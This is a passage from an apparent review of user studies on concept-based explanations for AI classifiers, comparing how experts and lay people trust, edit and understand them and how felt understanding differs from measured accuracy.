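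The results have simpler explanations, though this one could be true. The accurate Blackjack model was nearly always right, so editing it could hardly help, and 73 of the 84 edits were exploratory. A player might set the total to 20 to see what the model would recommend and then go back to their own hand. That would lower the measured accuracy of the concepts, and perhaps of the label, even if the player and the model agreed completely about how to play. An unchanged label also doesn't show that the model fails to use the relevant concepts. Totals of 18 and 19 usually call for the same move, so correcting one to the other shouldn't change the label.

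The experts using the skin model changed an average of 2.5 of its 22 concepts on each image they edited. Verghese and colleagues found that partial corrections can make a model's predictions worse even when every correction is true. The list of concepts might also have been unsuitable. "Plaque" and "scale" are general descriptions of skin, and if the 22 concepts don't distinguish melanoma from keratosis well, correcting all of them would not fix the diagnosis. Researchers could check this by having a program enter the recorded value of every concept for the same ten photographs. If the wrong diagnoses remained wrong, the problem would be the model or its list of concepts, not the experts' corrections.

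Editing improved the labels only for the inaccurate Blackjack model. That model had trouble with aces and sevens, which any player can recognise, and the correct move depends entirely on the cards the concepts describe. People's corrections may therefore work when the fault is visible and the list of concepts is complete, but about 40 edited moves are not much evidence for a general rule.

### A second opinion or a guide

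Furby and colleagues suggest that agreement and accuracy moved differently in the two studies because experts used the model purely as a second opinion, while lay people may have followed it when they were unsure. The experts did report giving little weight to the model's predictions. The researchers worry that lay users will trust such models too much, because editing seemed to increase their agreement with the model without improving accuracy among those who used the accurate model.

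The overall figures don't fit this explanation well. If either group relied on its model too much, it was the experts. Players relied too little on the accurate model, agreeing with only 80% of its recommendations when accepting all of them would have made them right almost every time. They also agreed with the inaccurate model less often than it was right. The experts agreed with 77.5% of the first diagnoses from a model that was right on 70% of the images, so at least 7.5% of their answers repeated a mistake by the model.

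Some of the lay figures are hard to reconcile. People who saw the accurate model's concepts made the correct move 91.0% of the time but agreed with the model only 84.5% of the time, which shouldn't be possible if the model was right on 98.9% of their hands. The researchers averaged accuracy by participant, and if they averaged agreement by move, that may explain part of the gap. The model may also have been less accurate in play than in testing. Even then, people would have agreed with it too often only if it was right less than 84.5% of the time, and nothing in the results suggests that it was.

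A much larger experiment, on a different kind of explanation, better supports the idea that lay people are easier to sway. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used a dermatology AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Persuasive explanations made lay people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. When it was right, the explanations improved their diagnostic accuracy by about 13%. The effect was much weaker, though still present, among people with clinical training. Lay people may resist a concept display more easily, because a list of concepts doesn't contain an argument for the answer as a fluent paragraph does.

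### Students and doctors change places

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated domain knowledge from the other differences between doctors and lay people. They gave 22 computer science students and 22 doctors the same three tasks and controlled which participants knew the relevant rule.

| Task | Who knew the rule |
|---|---|
| Male or female monarch butterfly | Students, whom the researchers taught |
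| Monarch or viceroy butterfly | Both groups, whom the researchers taught |
| Pneumonia or collapsed lung on a chest x-ray | Doctors, from their training |

The rules were simple; for example, male monarchs have black spots on their hindwings and females don't. If the differences between the groups came from medical training or age, doctors should behave the same way on every task. If they came from knowing the rule, students should behave like experts on the first task and like lay people on the third.

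Participants imagined advising an organisation on which models to recommend. They classified each image themselves and then saw an explanation of a model's prediction. The explanation was a highlighted region with a score from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation reflects what the model does. The researchers made up the models and explanations. They drew the highlighting by hand, so that it either fitted domain knowledge or clearly did not, and set the scores very high or very low, such as 0.95 or 0.05. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate and that each image involved a different model.

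Participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). The table shows how much each property of the explanation changed the average rating.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors, x-rays (experts) | Students, butterfly sex (taught) | Students, x-rays (lay) | Doctors, butterfly sex (untaught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting fits the rule, faithfulness high | +1.81 | +1.50 | +0.23 | −0.10 |
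| Highlighting fits the rule, faithfulness low | +1.11 | +1.05 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Faithfulness high, highlighting fits the rule | +0.82 | +0.50 | +0.32 | +0.45 |
| Faithfulness high, highlighting doesn't fit | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.80 |

Participants who knew the rule for a task rated a model much lower when its highlighting contradicted that rule. Doctors did this with x-rays and students did it with butterflies, and both groups reacted the same way on the task that the researchers had taught to everyone. A few minutes of teaching therefore reproduced what looks like an effect of medical expertise, because it gave participants a rule to check the highlighting against.

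Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four tests supports this, the one in which the doctors judged butterflies. The students judging x-rays barely reacted to either property, although some of them said they had used the score because they couldn't judge the highlighting. The doctors judging x-rays responded more strongly to faithfulness than those students did, provided the highlighting was in the right place. That result (*p* = 0.0026) narrowly missed significance, because correcting for 36 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0014. The paper gives the threshold as 0.0001, but the results it marks as significant fit 0.0014.

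Han and colleagues also seem to misdescribe who counted as a lay person. They write that they kept only lay participants who had misclassified all four images. Someone guessing would do that about once in 16 tries, yet the reported averages fit groups of 20 doctors and 22 students, nearly everyone who took part. The researchers probably excluded people who got all four right.

The researchers describe the experts' behaviour as a cognitive bias, because people should check that an explanation is faithful before they interpret it. This is only partly fair, since a doctor has good reason to distrust a model when a faithful explanation highlights the wrong part of the lung. But wrong highlighting also lowered the doctors' ratings by 1.11 points when a low faithfulness score meant that the explanation revealed almost nothing about the model. That drop was smaller than the one for faithful explanations,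 but there should have been almost no drop at all.

These explanations highlighted a region without naming a property, so they weren't concept explanations, and participants couldn't edit anything. But a list of concepts could create the same problem. A familiar concept may reassure a dermatologist even if leakage has affected its value. In Chanda and colleagues' first melanoma study, clinicians also trusted the model somewhat more when its reasons for diagnosing melanoma were similar to their own. Lay people are less likely to be reassured this way, but also less likely to notice a reason that makes no medical sense. No one seems to have repeated the role swap with named concepts, which would show how far the result applies to concept explanations.

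### When "expert" means computer scientist

A survey on discovered concepts in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) appears to give the opposite result, with experts more willing than lay people to accept an unexpected explanation. The paper's method, RLPO, trains an image generator to produce pictures of concepts with high TCAV scores, meaning that the classifier is sensitive to them, rather than cutting candidate concepts out of existing photographs. For the class "zebra", it produced pictures of stripes, but also of trees and mud.

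Fifty people each saw ten photographs. Each photograph came with two concepts that had similar importance scores. An older method had cut one from images of the same class, and RLPO had generated the other. Participants could mark either concept, both or neither as a possible reason for the network's classification.

| Share of answers that recognised the concept | Lay participants | "Experts" |
|---|---|---|
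| Concept cut from class images | 93.5% | 89.6% |
| Concept generated by RLPO | 8.5% | 34.6% |

Taparia and colleagues write that only people with domain-specific knowledge could identify the generated concepts as important. Their experts, however, were computer science graduates who knew about explainability and had a working knowledge of AI but no special knowledge of zebras. They probably knew that image classifiers often rely on backgrounds and textures, which makes a picture of trees a more plausible answer. A zoologist without that knowledge might have rejected the trees as firmly as the doctors rejected highlighting on the wrong part of an x-ray.

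The two studies don't conflict, because their participants had different kinds of knowledge. Someone who knows the domain can judge whether a model's output has a good basis, while someone who knows about AI has a better idea of what that basis might be. If a study calls either group "experts" without saying which kind, a hospital could expect a radiologist to spot biases that a machine-learning engineer would suspect.

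The size of the gap in the survey is also uncertain. Lay participants chose about 1.02 concepts per question and the computer scientists about 1.24, so some of the gap may come from the computer scientists' greater willingness to choose both options. Doing so carried no penalty, because every option had a high importance score. The survey needed some concepts that the network did not use, to test whether the computer scientists could tell them from the ones it did use.

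Even the computer scientists, who knew about AI, missed about two-thirds of the generated concepts. In a study by Taparia and colleagues, 19 machine-learning engineers chose which concepts mattered for recognising a zebra, without knowing that all of the concepts mattered. Every engineer chose the stripes and some chose the mud, but most missed the trees.

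## Felt understanding and measured performance

Researchers have asked people what they think of concept explanations, as well as testing what people do with them. The answers are mostly favourable. Some researchers also measured performance, so we can check whether people did better with the explanations they liked or trusted.

### What birdwatchers wanted from explanations

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose participants ranging from people who knew nothing about birds to longtime birdwatchers and people who worked with birds professionally, and from people who didn't know that Merlin uses AI to people who worked with AI every day. The researchers graded both kinds of knowledge as low, medium or high, and each of the nine combinations included at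 least one participant.

The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made mock-up explanations for three real identifications. One identification was correct, one was a mistake an experienced birdwatcher might make, and one was a mistake a person wouldn't make. Participants saw each identification explained with a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of weighted concepts, and prototypes. A prototype explanation draws boxes around parts of the user's photograph and shows matching parts of other birds.

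Eight participants wanted the app to show its confidence even before they saw the mock-ups. After seeing them, participants described four ways they would use explanations.

| Intended use | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Learning to identify birds on their own | 14 |
| Deciding when to trust the app | 7 |
| Giving the app better photographs or recordings | 4 |
| Giving the developers feedback | 3 |

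Few experiments have measured the most popular of these uses. Das and colleagues tested whether concept explanations taught people to play a game, but most researchers measured the decisions people made while seeing the model's output. Those measurements could miss learning, since a birdwatcher might learn from an explanation that doesn't help identify the current bird.

Participants mostly liked the concept lists because birdwatchers use the same kinds of features to identify birds and to teach others to identify them. One said they wouldn't believe an identification if the explanation listed red feathers that weren't in the photograph, which is the kind of check concept bottleneck models are meant to allow.

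Four participants, none of them beginners, found concepts such as "long beak" and "white body" too general, and one suggested terms such as "rump" and "wingbars". Crowdworkers in Barker and colleagues' study had trouble understanding some technical concepts like these, so a list that satisfies experienced birdwatchers may confuse others. Seven participants wanted the numbers to be easier to understand, including one who asked whether 1.7 was good. Four found the whole format overwhelming or unattractive, and three of them knew little about AI.

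Fourteen participants liked prototypes best, partly because the boxes showed where to look. Kim and colleagues suggest combining prototypes with concepts by attaching a concept name to each box.

Some participants also saw risks. Two asked whether a concept list would show how the model had reached its answer or come from a separate program that explains the answer afterwards. Two others worried that a convincing explanation would make users more likely to believe a wrong identification, which could teach beginners the wrong name for a bird.

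These interviews show only what participants hoped to do with the explanations, since nobody used them to identify a bird. In a survey, the participants wanted to know about nearly every aspect of the AI, but when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, half said or implied that they wouldn't go far out of their way.

### Usability ratings and preference surveys

Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, software for exploring concepts discovered in an image classifier. They tested it with ten people who were not experts in deep learning, although nine were graduate students in computer science. Participants looked for sensible and incomprehensible concepts in a class, compared two similar classes, and searched for concepts shared by seven kinds of vehicle. They thought aloud as they worked and then rated the software.

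Participants mostly gave the software high ratings for ease of use, learning and understanding, but they also had trouble interpreting the model's concepts. They could see no pattern in some groups of image patches, and trying to interpret these groups could stop the analysis. Four participants struggled to link concepts to parts of an image. Another wondered why the lettering "police" counted against the label "police van".

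A couple of participants noticed without prompting that some photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers. This is better evidence of usefulness than a rating, but the study had no comparison group, and the participants might have noticed this by looking through the photographs without any concepts.

In a preference survey in *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification* (2022), crowdworkers chose the best explanation of a video's label from four lists of concepts. Two lists came from concept bottleneck models, one of which also learned how important each concept was. The third list used single words as concepts, and the fourth was a random selection of common concepts.

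The model that learned importance won 68% of the votes for baseball videos and 57% for everyday videos. The other bottleneck model came second with 20% and 28%. Since every option was a list of concepts, the survey can't show that people prefer concepts to heatmaps, or to no explanation. The winning model also misclassified more than 30% of the videos in each collection, and the votes don't show whether its explanations would have helped people notice these errors.

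Jeyakumar and colleagues, who also ran the video survey, then compared explanations of activities detected by motion sensors. Their system, X-CHAR, explains a label by listing simple activities in order. For example, it might label a nurse's work "unsanitary care" because the nurse measured a patient's blood glucose before cleaning the patient instead of after. For each question, the 75 crowdworkers saw the model's label and two explanations, and chose the one that was easy to understand and explained the label better.

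| How often people chose X-CHAR | Nurse activities | Opportunity dataset | CRAA dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a heatmap or similar examples | 76.9% | 88.4% | 71.8% |
| Over another concept explanation | 84.8% | 75.6% | 82.5% |

Jeyakumar and colleagues conclude that people prefer concepts to explanations that point to parts of the sensor data. But they compared only one concept method, X-CHAR, with those explanations, and people preferred X-CHAR to other concept methods by a similar margin. People may have liked X-CHAR's ordered list of concepts with times, which an ordinary concept bottleneck model doesn't provide.

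People understandably chose a list of activities over a graph of a smartwatch's acceleration, since most people can't read such a graph. For the same reason, they couldn't have used the graph to check whether the listed activities had taken place, and a wrong list would have been just as easy to read.

### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate how deeply they understand how something works. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, lay people rated how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain how these worked.

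Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely causes. People overestimate how well they remember what they have seen, have little practice in giving explanations, and don't know what a complete explanation would include. They also assume that if they can name the parts of a system, they know how it works.

That last mistake seems especially likely with concept explanations, because they consist largely of names. In the invented sparrow model, a user who sees "white throat" beside the label "species B" may feel that the label makes sense, but still could not predict how the model would label the bird if it also had a striped chest, because that depends on the weights.

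Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input's features:

*prediction = average prediction + contributions of the features*

Participants imagined lending money through an online platform. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and the colour of each fact about the borrower showed how much it had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers held individual sessions with 40 people and ran the study online with 107 crowdworkers. In both, they tested participants on how the model behaved in general and asked how well they felt they understood it.

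Participants felt they understood less when the researchers examined their understanding, so a rating given straight after reading the explanations would have been too high by their own later judgement. The decrease alone doesn't show how much they actually understood, because a hard test can also make someone who understands a model well less confident. It is better to compare ratings with test scores.

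The result probably applies to some concept models more than others. SHAP explains one prediction at a time, and a feature's contribution can vary from case to case. A missed payment might add 20 points to one borrower's risk and 5 to another's, so a user who generalises from the first borrower will be wrong about the second. In a concept bottleneck model that adds up weighted concepts, "striped chest" has the same weight for every bird, so generalising is safer. It is less safe with models such as De Santis and colleagues' model, which sets new weights for each image, or with models whose concept values leak other information. Nobody seems to have run the same before-and-after test with named concepts.

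Explanations that are easy to understand can lead people to read too much into them. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of simple models and asked them to judge statements, some of which followed from the explanation and some of which it didn't cover. People understood feature-importance charts and pictures of the model's decision boundary best, but also drew more unsupported conclusions from them than from the other two types of explanation. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't support them.

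A similar mistake is easy to make with a concept intervention, although Xuan and colleagues did not test concepts. A user who switches on "crested head" and sees the label change learns that this concept can change the label for this bird, but may also conclude that it is the model's most important concept. The label may have changed only because the bird was a borderline case.

Rong and colleagues found in their survey that explanations tended to increase people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on how well they did when their understanding was tested. Of the 97 papers, they classified 22 as measuring felt understanding and 25 as measuring tested understanding, with only nine in both groups.

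Felt understanding and measured performance can favor different explanations. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people thought a transparent explanation was easier to understand than one based on Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP, but they scored higher on tests of understanding with the Shapley explanation.

People may judge their understanding of an explanation more accurately if they use it before rating it. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, found that physics students overestimated their understanding less if they had to apply an explanatory video to a new problem after watching it. Students who knew less to begin with were more likely to overestimate it. If the same is true of AI explanations, lay participants' ratings in an unfamiliar domain would need the most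 caution.

### The preferred explanation and the model's mistakes

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations that resemble concepts more closely. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four meals the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

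The researchers used these explanations in two online experiments. In the first, a forward-prediction test, participants knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, they judged the fat content themselves with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and preferred more | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
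| Better for recognising the AI's errors | n/a | Similar meals |

The results of the prediction experiment wrongly suggested that people would prefer the similar meals in real use. In the decision experiment, people preferred the ingredient lists, even though they recognised more of the AI's errors with the similar meals.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's output forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions may ignore it to save effort. Several tests of concept explanations, including those by Ramaswamy and colleagues and by Dubey and colleagues, used this prediction task, known as forward prediction, so their scores may be a poor guide to which explanation would work best in practice.

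Thinking aloud can create a similar problem. In a third study, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to explain their reasoning while they made decisions, and found that this may have made them think harder than usual. The *ConceptExplainer* sessions used the same technique, so people using the software alone might examine the concepts less carefully.

An ingredient list is a set of named properties that the AI has detected, much like the concept list in a bottleneck model, and it can expose the same kind of error. In one example, the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed. The finding therefore counts against the assumption that people catch errors most easily when the explanation uses words.

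However, the lists had no weights and participants couldn't edit them. The researchers also simulated the AI, so leakage could not affect the ingredients. The study compared only two types of explanation, and people preferred the less useful one. This one result shows that preference can mislead, but not how often it does.

### Felt and measured effects side by side

The table shows what people felt and how they performed, mostly in concept studies that measured both. It includes Buçinca and colleagues' ingredient lists because they closely resemble concepts. It omits Furby and colleagues, who measured trust as agreement with the model. They also collected causability scores, but those rate an explanation, so they have no clear equivalent for people who saw only a label.

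| Study and comparison | Feeling or rating | Measured performance | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogani and colleagues, birds: editable concepts vs no support | Median confidence 4 vs 3, out of 6 | 83% vs 73% correct | Both higher |
| Hamm and colleagues, prostate MRI: interactive concepts | Positive results for trust and understanding | Positive results for scoring accuracy | Both higher |
| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma (2024): concepts vs diagnosis only | Trust and confidence each up about 0.3 on a 1–10 scale | Up 0.9 points, not significant | Only the feeling clearly higher |
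| Cai and colleagues, tissue images: search controls vs ordinary search | More trust | Diagnoses no less accurate, no gain claimed | Only the feeling clearly higher |
| Das and colleagues, Lunar Lander: before vs after plain concepts | Participants tended to think they had improved | Score changed by −0.04 | Only the feeling higher |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails: concepts vs no support | Confidence unchanged | 83% vs 76% correct | Only performance higher |
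| ECO-Concept study, text: older concept methods vs no explanation | Confidence tended to be low | Better predictions of the model's output | Performance higher despite low confidence |
| Bogani and colleagues, birds: people who edited vs label only | "Better than a novice": median 4 vs 5, out of 7 | 86% vs 79% correct | Rating lower, performance higher |
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals: ingredient lists vs similar meals | More trust, and people preferred the lists | People recognised fewer of the AI's errors | Rating higher, performance lower |

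The comparison group matters more than the number of rows with each pattern. The first row compares editable concepts against no support, so the model's label could account for much of both increases. The second row comes from only seven readers. The melanoma row is more informative because it compares concepts against the diagnosis alone.

Even in the melanoma study, the contrast between feelings and accuracy may partly reflect how precisely researchers can measure each. A rating from 1 to 10 can capture a slight change in trust, whereas a diagnosis is only right or wrong. A study may therefore be large enough to detect a small rise in trust but too small to detect a small rise in accuracy, so the result doesn't show that only the clinicians' feelings changed.

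In Das and colleagues' study, participants tended to think they had improved even if they saw no explanation. Without a comparison group, the answers of those who did see one would have looked like evidence that the explanations worked.

A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that people performed worse. In the bird study, people who used the editing controls seemed less impressed, but they made more correct decisions than the label-only group. A company that collected only satisfaction scores could have removed the controls because of the lower ratings.

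### What the case for subjective measures needs

There could be good reasons to provide concepts even if average accuracy in a single session stays the same. People have to be willing to use an explanation, they may have to justify their decisions to others, and they may need to check a model that is usually right.

Acceptance matters because an explanation that nobody reads can't help. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations. Suppose one display raises accuracy by 3 points when doctors read it, but they read it for only 20% of patients. The average gain is 0.6 points. A display that adds 1 point but that doctors read for 80% of patients gives an average gain of 0.8 points, so it is the better choice. But popularity doesn't help if reading the display doesn't improve accuracy, and it does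 harm if the display leads doctors to accept more wrong diagnoses.

To support this argument, researchers would need to show that ratings predict use. They could collect ratings when a hospital introduces a system, then record for several months how often each doctor opens its explanations. If doctors who rated the explanations highly stopped opening them after a week, the ratings would have little value.

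Accountability is a separate reason to explain a decision. Chromik and colleagues note that people who act on a model's predictions may have to answer for their decisions, and that they use explanations to assure themselves that the model is trustworthy. Xuan and colleagues cite European data-protection law, which they say gives people a right to meaningful explanations of automated decisions. A patient or a borrower could reasonably want to know the reason for a decision even if knowing it changes nothing.

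But the reason has to be true, and questionnaires can't detect a false one because people can be just as satisfied with it. Researchers would have to establish what the model relied on, as Sixt and colleagues did with their invented animals, and test whether people can use the explanation to challenge decisions made for bad reasons.

The argument about checking is the easiest to test, and the existing evidence is not encouraging. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said they would reject an identification if its concepts were wrong. But in Bogani and colleagues' experiments, people who could correct the concepts left most of the wrong ones unchanged. Those who did edit gave lower ratings, which also suggests that people who think highly of a model may not be in the habit of checking it.

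A fair test would randomly assign people to see a label alone, with concepts, or with editable concepts over weeks of ordinary work. It would include some cases where the researchers know the model is wrong, with safeguards to prevent harm. The researchers could count how often people examined the concepts, rejected wrong labels, and rejected correct ones. If concepts helped people catch more of the model's rare errors without rejecting more correct labels, they could be worth having even if average accuracy barely changed. Ratings would be a useful early measure if they predicted which people improved in this way.
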